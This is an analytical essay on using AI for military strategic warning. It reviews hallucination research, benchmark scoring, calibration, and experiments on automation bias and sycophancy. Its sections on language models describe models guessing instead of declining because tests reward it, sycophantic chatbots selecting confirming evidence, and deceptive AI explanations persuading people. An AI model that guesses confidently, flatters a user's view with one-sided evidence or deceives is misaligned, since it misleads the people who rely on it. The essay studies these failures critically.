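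The response also contaminates the evidence. If Chinese ships move towards the patrol aircraft, the system might raise its score from 80% to 90%. But if China would have reacted to the flights in the same way whatever the exercise was for, the movement is not evidence of the exercise's purpose. Its likelihood ratio is 1, like that of a reworded report. To avoid this error, the system would need a record of what its own side had just done, and those operations may be too secret to include.

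### The argument that AI makes escalation more likely

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues in *AI and the Bomb* (2023) that AI could help push nuclear-armed rivals into a war neither wants, partly by shortening the time leaders have to decide. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, put more weight on the loss of human judgement. They note that governments interpret each other assuming that human deliberation, fear and restraint guide the choice to fight, and that software may make this assumption false. They discuss a hypothetical case by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which an autonomous underwater vehicle fails to recognise a warning shot, which contributes to a war.

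These accounts differ, but the general argument needs all of the following premises.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staffs use machine assessments to judge whether an attack is coming | Empirical, and partly a forecast | Audits show that staffs keep them out of warning reports |
| Some assessments claim more about intentions than the evidence supports | Partly conceptual, since images can't show intentions; how often it happens is empirical | A long record of well-calibrated forecasts made in advance |
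| Officials accept these assessments too readily | Empirical | Officials catch wrong machine assessments at least as often as wrong human ones |
| Leaders respond in ways the other side can see | Empirical | False warnings usually lead only to quiet, reversible steps |
| The other side answers in kind | Empirical | Opponents usually wait or back down |
| All this happens more often with AI than without it | Empirical, but requires a comparison that is hard to observe | Staffs with the tools cause no more escalation in similar crises than staffs without them |

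The RSIS commentary relies on fewer of these premises than the others do. It argues that sensible officials using a reliable system can still take a visible precaution that the other side misreads. Better software or training would therefore not remove the danger, but the commentary offers no data on how often this happens.

There is good evidence that intelligence analysts already use AI, so its output reaches leaders indirectly. Erskine and Miller go further and call a more direct role in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that their proposal remains speculative. They cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested systems for anticipating attacks. These tests don't show that any government relied on the results when deciding whether to fight.

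Some assessments are also likely to go beyond the evidence, because attacks are so rare and leaders may not have decided what to do.

It is less certain whether officials will accept such assessments too readily. Erskine and Miller fear that a leader's role could shrink to endorsing outputs that nobody in the room can understand or check. But they also see a further complication in the United States, where 18 intelligence organisations may each build their own systems and send the president competing assessments. Competing assessments could also help, because they would bring back the explanations that a single score leaves out. That benefit would be much smaller if the systems relied on the same commercial model, since they would probably make the same mistakes.

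Joint Sword-2024A is weak evidence against the idea that the other side will answer in kind. Governments responded visibly, with diplomatic signals and closer monitoring, and no war followed. One exercise can't settle the question, particularly because Beijing had chosen the timing and may have expected the reaction.

The type of response also matters. *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics Conflict Escalation*, published on the Australian defence website The Forge, cites Erik Lin-Greenberg's finding that losing a drone tends to provoke less aggressive retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. The finding concerns vehicles, not machine analysis, but a government worried about a false warning might still prefer to send a drone to investigate.

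The comparison with human staffs is the most important premise and the hardest to test. Without it, the argument shows only that machine analysis could lead to escalation, which is equally true of human analysis. Suppose, with invented figures, that a staff without AI misreads 20% of ambiguous exercises as preparation for attack. Leaders accept 40% of those misreadings, respond visibly to half of the ones they accept, and provoke an answer in kind a fifth of the time. Escalation then follows 0.8% of exercises:

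0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.008

If a new system halves the misreadings but leaders become twice as likely to accept them, the overall risk is still 0.8%. So critics can be right that people trust the system too much, and supporters can be right that it makes fewer mistakes, without either side showing whether that risk has risen.

### Why leaders might become more careful

Horowitz gives the opposing case in most detail in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a Texas National Security Review article. He thinks there are logical arguments on both sides and too little evidence to decide between them. But he says many of the pessimistic arguments assume that states will act against their own interests. Militaries want systems that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. If they know that developers had to train a missile-warning model on simulated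 attacks, they may give people a larger role. Faster detection could also give a leader more time to discover that a warning is false.

Horowitz expects enthusiasm to make people trust a technology too much at first, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. Accidents and disappointment may then create a "trust gap", in which people trust it less than its performance warrants. He cites Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. With experience, trust should eventually match performance.

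If this is right, officials' over-trust may be a temporary problem. The trust gap is also dangerous, because leaders might ignore software that could have exposed a false warning. Horowitz allows, though, that a little too much distrust could be a useful safeguard in detecting missile attacks.

Horowitz's account seems more plausible for tools that people can check every day than for strategic warning. A drone operator quickly learns whether a classifier can recognise a lorry, but a warning officer may never see a true alarm and may have to switch to a new model before learning the faults of the old one. Horowitz also says that not every technology goes through a cycle of hype and disappointment.

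Horowitz also expects caution to vary between countries. States confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to take risks with AI. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. The argument for caution is therefore weakest where leaders already fear a surprise attack. AI could add to that fear if it helped an enemy track mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts this would make a disarming strike practical, partly because the launchers could move before the weapons arrived, but a frightened government might disagree.

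Better analysis could also reassure planners. In a policy brief in Erskine's report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes discuss "security dilemma sensibility", or being open to the possibility that an opponent is acting out of fear and that one's own actions helped cause it. They suggest AI could support this by finding patterns in historical and current data that analysts overlook. During an exercise near Taiwan, for instance, a system might show that the planners' own side had just increased patrols, or that similar exercises had ended without an attack. Wheeler and Holmes rely on thought experiments about past crises, including the Cuban missile crisis, which illustrate how AI might help but don't establish that it does. They also warn that relying too much on data could crowd out the personal contact through which leaders build trust.

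Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay raise a different objection in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They distinguish prediction, which uses data to fill in missing information, from judgement, which determines why a prediction matters. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and war often lacks both. They therefore expect forces that use AI to face a great deal of uncertainty and organisational friction, rather than fight the rapid machine-led wars many people imagine. Even a perfect forecast of an 80% chance of a blockade would not settle how much risk a government should take to prevent one. This is a good reason to doubt that software will replace leaders' decisions, but a confident label from the software makes it easier for leaders to miss that they still have a judgement to make.

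Leaders may also fail to act on a warning. Schelling's foreword, as quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), lists procrastination and prolonged internal disagreement among the causes of surprise. He adds that people tend to wait until they are certain the crisis has come, and by then they have usually missed their chance. If leaders react to machine warnings the same way, a false alarm about Taiwan may lead to another meeting instead of a deployment, but the same delay after a true alarm could leave Taiwan's defenders unprepared.

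## What tests of language models show

A confident label does less harm if the system that produced it is usually right, or if the system gives no answer when there is little evidence. Researchers have tested language models on both, mostly using public facts.

### Why models state falsehoods fluently

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

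Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the text in a vast collection of documents. Spelling and grammar follow patterns with millions of examples, so the model rarely gets them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't work it out from other people's. But it has learned what a birthday looks like, so it produces a plausible date in a well-formed sentence. For the same reason, a false claim about a ship's port call reads as smoothly as a true one.

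Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Any pretrained model can do the second task, because a tester can check whether it gives the statement a probability above some cut-off. They prove that, approximately,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

where half the statements in the judging test are true and half are false. If the model misjudges 10% of them, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false. The full formula subtracts two correction terms. They are small when each question has many more wrong answers than right ones (a birthday has 364) and when the model is well calibrated, which pretraining encourages. For facts without a pattern, the result is simpler. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays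 wrong. Much of what a warning staff wants to know, such as where one landing ship usually berths, is this sort of fact.

Other errors have different causes, and better models can remove them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, partly because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counts them reliably. Hallucination is also avoidable in principle. A program that used only a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would answer too few questions to be much use to an analyst.

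### When guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining falsehoods to how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even at p = 0.01 guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know".

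Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p exceeds t. The table shows what happens to a model that is 80% confident.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
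| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 (the paper prints 2, a slip) | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |

A general faces the same trade-off when deciding how likely a threat must be before acting. Kalai and colleagues want each test's instructions to state the threshold, so that developers can't dispute the penalty afterwards. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also finds no reward for declining to answer in four other widely used tests. One is MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, where random guessing earns an average of 0.25 points per question.

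The algebra is sound but doesn't show how much hallucination the scoring causes. That depends on how hard developers tune their models for these tests, and Kalai and colleagues did not test the effect by training a model under both scoring rules. Some rankings have also begun to change. Version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes a test that deducts points for wrong answers.

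### How often current models give false answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced that test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Models must answer from memory, without searching. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores −1 and declining to answer scores 0. Overall scores range from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page.

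In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These totals don't show how often each model guesses, but the published figures allow a rough estimate for two of them, assuming partly correct answers score zero.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
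|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly correct | about 10% | about 37% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | 68 | about 59 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 | about −130 | about 18 |

Fable gives more correct answers, but Carbon would be safer for a staff that might act on a wrong one. The last row assumes that neither model's behaviour changes as the penalty rises, but a model whose instructions state the penalty might decline to answer more often.

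The "hallucination rate" on the same page is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but this doesn't mean that 4% of its answers are false. Fable's rate, by the reconstruction above, would be almost 70%. A model can also get a low rate by hardly ever answering, which is probably why a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the earlier version, at 1%. And a model can get better at answering correctly without getting better at declining questions it can't answer. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than its peers but declined to answer less often.

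Declining to answer can reduce hallucinations, but it can also make a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, two small models each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 30% and Gemma-2-9B on 59%, because Llama declined much more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of all questions. A warning tool that declined that often would leave its users to find about half the threats themselves.

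A developer's published hallucination rate is of little use without the method behind it, because the figure can change considerably within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that, on the day OpenAI launched Astra, its announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of performance.

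### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration directly, a tester needs the model's stated confidence in each answer. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

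Suppose a system makes 100 claims about ship movements, with these invented results:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 13 percentage points. This average hides the system's worst feature, that it overstates its accuracy most when it is most confident. Planners are most likely to act on those confident claims.

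A low ECE doesn't make a system useful either. At the earlier base rate of 1 week in 1,000, a system that reports a 0.1% chance every week has an ECE of zero but never gives a warning.

Further training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. In OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward preferred answers. Users normally get the version that has had this training.

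The AA-Omniscience results are only an indirect check on newer models because they record whether a model answered, not how confident it was. By the reconstruction above, Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it answered outright and Fable on about 76%. Kalai and colleagues propose a better check, which is to run the same questions with several confidence thresholds in the instructions and see whether accuracy rises to match. A military staff could do this with its own questions, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

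### What happens when models combine sources

A model used for analysis can usually search documents, which makes it more accurate than when it answers from memory. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models on 950 conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, a second model adds two follow-up questions to each opening question, so early mistakes can carry over into later answers. A judging model then reads the full text of the sources cited in the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but it still hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search, compared with about 60% without it. GPT-5.2 with search hallucinated in 38%. Newer models may do better.

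Kalai and colleagues offer one reason. If a search finds nothing conclusive, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess. Search also can't prevent mistakes in combining documents that are individually correct. These invented examples use the harbour with forty lorries:

| Error | In the reports | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Conflated entities | The army's 12th Brigade loads ammunition. The marines' 12th Brigade moves to the coast. | The 12th Brigade has moved to the coast with ammunition. |
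| Unsupported inference | Lorries arrive on Monday. Fuel arrives on Tuesday. | The lorries refuelled ready for loading. |
| Lost caveat | An untested source claims that the navy has cancelled leave. | The navy has cancelled leave. |

Each of these summaries could carry a citation to a genuine report, so a working link is little evidence that a summary is accurate. Citations make errors easier to find only if somebody opens the report and compares it with the claim.

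A language model may also accept mistakes from a tool that supplies it with information. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured this in software security, using 916 pairs of program functions. Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Models had to say which functions were safe with the help of notes from an analysis tool, some of which were fabricated. The fabricated notes included false assurances, which listed a missing safety check as present, and false alarms, which listed an existing check as missing.

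False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Liu and Gao confirmed the difference on seven further models. If it also holds for military warning, the most dangerous input would be a tool labelling a real attack a "routine exercise". The comparison is imperfect because the models were given the whole function and could check an alarm against it, whereas a model can't visit a harbour to see whether the lorries are there. False alarms could therefore do more damage in intelligence work than they did in this experiment.

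Liu and Gao also cite ClashEval, an earlier experiment in which models replaced their own correct answer with incorrect retrieved material in more than 60% of cases. They did so less often when the error was implausible, but that gives little protection against a foreign intelligence service, which designs its deceptions to be plausible.

Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. The instruction that worked best on Liu and Gao's first set of functions failed on a new set. It worked better to check each of the tool's claims in a separate request and then show the model which ones had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

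### Whether stated reasons reveal how a model reached its answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, which often improves the answer, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out a word letter by letter. But the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer. Liu and Gao cite research in which models often gave fabricated or unverifiable reasons even when their verdicts on a program's security were correct.

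Their own preliminary work, which contains a milder example, asked a DeepSeek model to predict the output of short programs and checked 1,257 claims in its reasoning. Few were wrong, but several of the errors appeared in reasoning that ended in the correct answer. When the same model audited programs for security flaws, its statements about the code were almost always accurate, and its mistakes were in the conclusions it drew from them. An officer who verified every factual statement in such an explanation could still approve a bad conclusion.

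A model's explanations are useful as lists of things to check. To find out what actually influenced an answer, a staff can change the input, as Liu and Gao did when they changed the notes but not the code. Suppose a summary gives fuel deliveries as the main evidence for a landing. The staff could delete the fuel reports and ask again several times. If the model still predicts a landing with the same confidence, fuel was probably not the main reason.

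### The same crisis, different advice

A model's answers also vary by chance, so the staff would have to ask several times. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured this variation in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They described a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait to five models and asked for written advice to the US president. Each model answered the identical prompt 20 times, and the researchers repeated the whole exercise 20 times.

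The researchers compared the answers using BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. Their inconsistency score is 1 minus that similarity, averaged over every pair of answers, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. They checked the scale by altering ordinary answers to general questions. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference in meaning.

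Each of the five models gave answers that differed in meaning. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. In one pair of GPT-4 answers with a score of 0.73, both began with diplomacy at the United Nations. The first then called for withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and holding back further troops. The second called for spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences and authorising crews to use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia vessels.

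Shrivastava and colleagues then varied the conditions.

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| A US ship misfires and causes Chinese casualties; Beijing either calls for calm or seeks more control of Taiwan | More consistent answers, perhaps because the situation leaves fewer sensible options |
| Colours replace the names of countries | Little difference for most models |
| A lower "temperature", the setting that controls randomness | More consistent answers, but still with differences in meaning at 0.2 |
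| Same meaning, different wording, at temperature 0 | About as inconsistent as temperature 0.2 for most models |
| A different crisis, country or role for the model, at temperature 0 | About as inconsistent as temperature 0.6 to 0.8 for most models |

In every model they compared at the default temperature of 1.0, random sampling caused more inconsistency than rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that such rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling. Changing the crisis, the country or the role had a larger effect than rewording, but different crises may call for different advice, as they acknowledge.

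The study also has no human comparison. Two admirals might write memos about the same confrontation that differ just as much, and both memos might be sensible. A high score is therefore a reason not to rely on any single answer, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad.

All five models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Prompt War* (2025) put questions about military intervention to several models of similar age. Their average answers differed widely, but the models responded to much the same considerations, above all public support at home and the chance of victory. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the work to frontier models. It repeats runs, randomizes the order of answer options and adds sentences that frame the same scenario differently. It does not compare free-form advice as Shrivastava and colleagues did, so it can't show whether newer models would score lower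 on their measure. It also cites a finding by Touchent that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

A staff can ask a model the same question 20 times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that it is guessing, as the three birthdays would have suggested. Agreement is less informative, because answers from one model are not independent and the model can be wrong every time. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in all ten attempts.

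### From public questions to secret intelligence

Most of these tests have an answer key, which a question about another government's plans may lack. Test writers also want clear questions and reliable sources, whereas an opponent tries to make intelligence confusing.

Deception is also a problem for the theory. Kalai and colleagues build on earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, in which a "fact" is any statement that belongs to the kind of documents the model learns from. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no other notion of truth. Under this definition, a model that repeats a false report an enemy planted in those documents is not hallucinating, but a model that correctly infers something new is. Kalai and colleagues also assume the training text has no errors when they derive their minimum error rate, and they expect more errors with real text.

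Military tests are closer to planners' work but leave out much of its difficulty. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compares the legal and moral risks of models' decisions in a simulated conflict, but the simulation doesn't include random events or uncertain information. Its results also don't predict how models adapted for military use would behave, and outside researchers can't test those models.

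Public tests could make military systems look either better or worse than they are. A headquarters can give its model the relevant reports, so a test that makes models answer from memory may exaggerate the errors. But reports on a secret build-up are few, incomplete and sometimes false, so searching them will help a model less than searching the web helps it answer questions about a court case.

A more realistic test could borrow from tests of other professional work. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test of 120 private tasks and checks each piece of work against the source documents. Work with a single material hallucination gets no credit, even if the rest is good. An intelligence version could contain genuine reports, reworded duplicates and planted falsehoods, with some questions that the evidence can't settle. Obscure or invented crises would be better material than famous ones, since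 a model may have learned from history books how the famous ones ended.

Even a good result would apply only to the task tested. A model that passed a test on summarising reports from the harbour would still be untested at judging whether the ships were about to sail. Probasco and colleagues describe early products that vendors advertised as an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify units, analyse intelligence, suggest plans and send commands to a drone. They expect users to use such a tool for tasks that nobody has tested it on.

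## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Someone who uses a model for untested tasks has to notice its mistakes without help. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people notice machines' mistakes, first with automated cockpits and more recently with chatbots.

### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always right.

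Skitka reports in *Automation*, a study for NASA, that the aid gave no alert for 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed this bad advice 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed it.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%. People's stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will check it.

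Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was right on 88 of the 100. Using the aid makes sense if every event matters equally, but it may be a bad choice for a warning staff.

The students were doing several tasks at once, but divided attention doesn't fully explain the bias. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), also found it in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer in scans. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks and when their shift is ending. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also cite research linking consistent accuracy to more automation bias.

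### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answer

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they tested for it in 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

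In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Average confidence was 77 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65 without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

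People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway, and those who asked for help may already have been stuck. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm, because it compares randomly assigned groups.

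On average across right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. Shaw and Nave did not include a group that received advice from a person, so it is unclear whether people defer more to a chatbot than to a confident colleague.

Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* applied this research to the Pentagon and reported that users rely on AI even when they know it is wrong, but the results don't support that claim. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so most of them probably hadn't noticed the errors.

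Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because online text rarely mentions such details and the chatbot almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

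Another of these experiments paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Under this rule, answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% sure. People without the chatbot were 38% confident on average and got 33% right. People with the chatbot were 74% confident and got 17% right. Someone that confident would expect to gain by answering, so the mistake lay mainly in the confidence. The payments helped a little, since without them people with the chatbot got only 10% right and consulted it more often. But the payments barely changed how often people declined to answer.

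Marcoccia and colleagues then reminded people of the money before every question. People with the chatbot now declined 8% of the questions, up from 2% but still far below the 41% among people without it.

These experiments don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, since the questions were chosen to make the chatbot fail. Three models that were more advanced, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest question. People who had found chatbots reliable also had some reason to trust this one.

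### Misleading people with true examples

A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe it as biased sampling. Suppose a person has seen some data and tells a chatbot which hypothesis seems most likely. An unbiased source would reply with an example drawn from the world as it is, but a sycophantic chatbot replies with an example of the kind the hypothesis predicts. The person then treats that example as independent evidence.

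Batista and Griffiths prove that on average this gets people no closer to the truth, even if they all apply Bayes' rule perfectly:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average covers all the hypotheses people might put to the chatbot and all the examples it might return. The probability that the chatbot returns a particular d₁ is the chance that someone holds a hypothesis times the chance that the hypothesis produces d₁, summed over all hypotheses. This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel, leaving only the original belief.

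Individuals do become more certain, however, because each one keeps receiving support for the same idea. Suppose 60 of 100 analysts think the ships in the harbour are on exercise and 40 think they are preparing to invade. If each analyst asks a chatbot that picks out only the reports that fit their view, the split will still be about 60 to 40, but all 100 may become nearly certain, even if every report is genuine.

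Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. People often guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two". A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then offered more sequences, and people revised their guesses and rated their confidence over three rounds.

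| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences helped most because they included examples that people would not have thought to ask for. The steep fall in confidence among people who saw random sequences was mostly justified, since about 70% of them still had the wrong rule.

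The comparison between normal behaviour and random sequences was exploratory: Batista and Griffiths had not listed it among their main predictions. Also, 16% of people in the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. But even if all of those people had failed to find the rule, the random group would still have been about four times as successful as the group with the ordinary chatbot.

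### Which features make an answer convincing

A chatbot's answer is often fluent, detailed and confident, and it often agrees with what the user already thinks. Any of these qualities could make it persuasive, so experimenters need to vary them one at a time.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely it was that answers from three language models were right. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and from a trivia collection. The researchers could see each model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer), but the participants could not.

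To compare the two, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, but the confidence of people who read the models' normal explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence was a useful guide to which answers were right, but their explanations did not convey most of that information to readers.

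In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began "I am not sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose strongly as the wording became more certain. Their confidence also rose with length, but people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Longer explanations usually contain more reasons, so it isn't clear whether people responded to the reasons or to the length itself.

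*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also tested the effect of explanations. Participants judged news headlines or trivia statements after an AI system called each one true or false, with or without giving a reason. Deceptive systems that gave reasons convinced people more than honest systems did.

| Feature | Varied separately in these experiments? | Result |
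|---|---|---|
| Fluency | No | Unknown |
| Length of explanation | Yes, by Steyvers and colleagues | Higher confidence, but no better at spotting errors |
| Stated confidence | Yes, by Steyvers and colleagues | People believed confident wording more |
| Agreement with the user | Partly, by Batista and Griffiths | Confirming examples raised confidence and contradicting ones lowered it |

A chatbot can agree with people by praising them or by giving them supporting evidence. Batista and Griffiths told one chatbot to praise people enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about which sequences to choose. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that the choice of sequences did more harm than flattery did, although the experiment was not designed to settle that question.

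Fluency is the feature that critics of chatbots mention most readily, but it has the weakest evidence of a separate effect. Liu and Gao cite research in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood a subject well but learned the least. To isolate fluency, experimenters would need to give people the same content in polished and in clumsy prose.

### Attempts to make people check

One remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation. Liu and Gao cite research in which this reduced over-reliance. It should also stop a label such as "blockade rehearsal, 80%" from anchoring everyone's first estimate. But somebody has to do the work without the machine, so most of the time the machine saves is lost. A staff might therefore reserve this method for assessments that could lead to a visible response.

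Hiding the advice behind a button isn't enough. Marcoccia and colleagues found that, when no money was at stake, people declined 2% of questions if they had to request the advice and 1% if it appeared automatically.

Telling people how uncertain a model is has had mixed results. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two matched. People became better at judging when the model was right. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An officer who learns that an assessment is doubtful has more options than they did, such as ordering another satellite pass.

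None of these experiments tested the effect of source links alone, but the flight simulator results give reason to doubt how much links would help. The students followed bad advice about two times in three, even though the gauges were on the same screen as the aid and the students knew the gauges were always right. Links may help people who would otherwise never look at the contrary evidence, but they will do less for people who see it and follow the machine anyway, which Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias.

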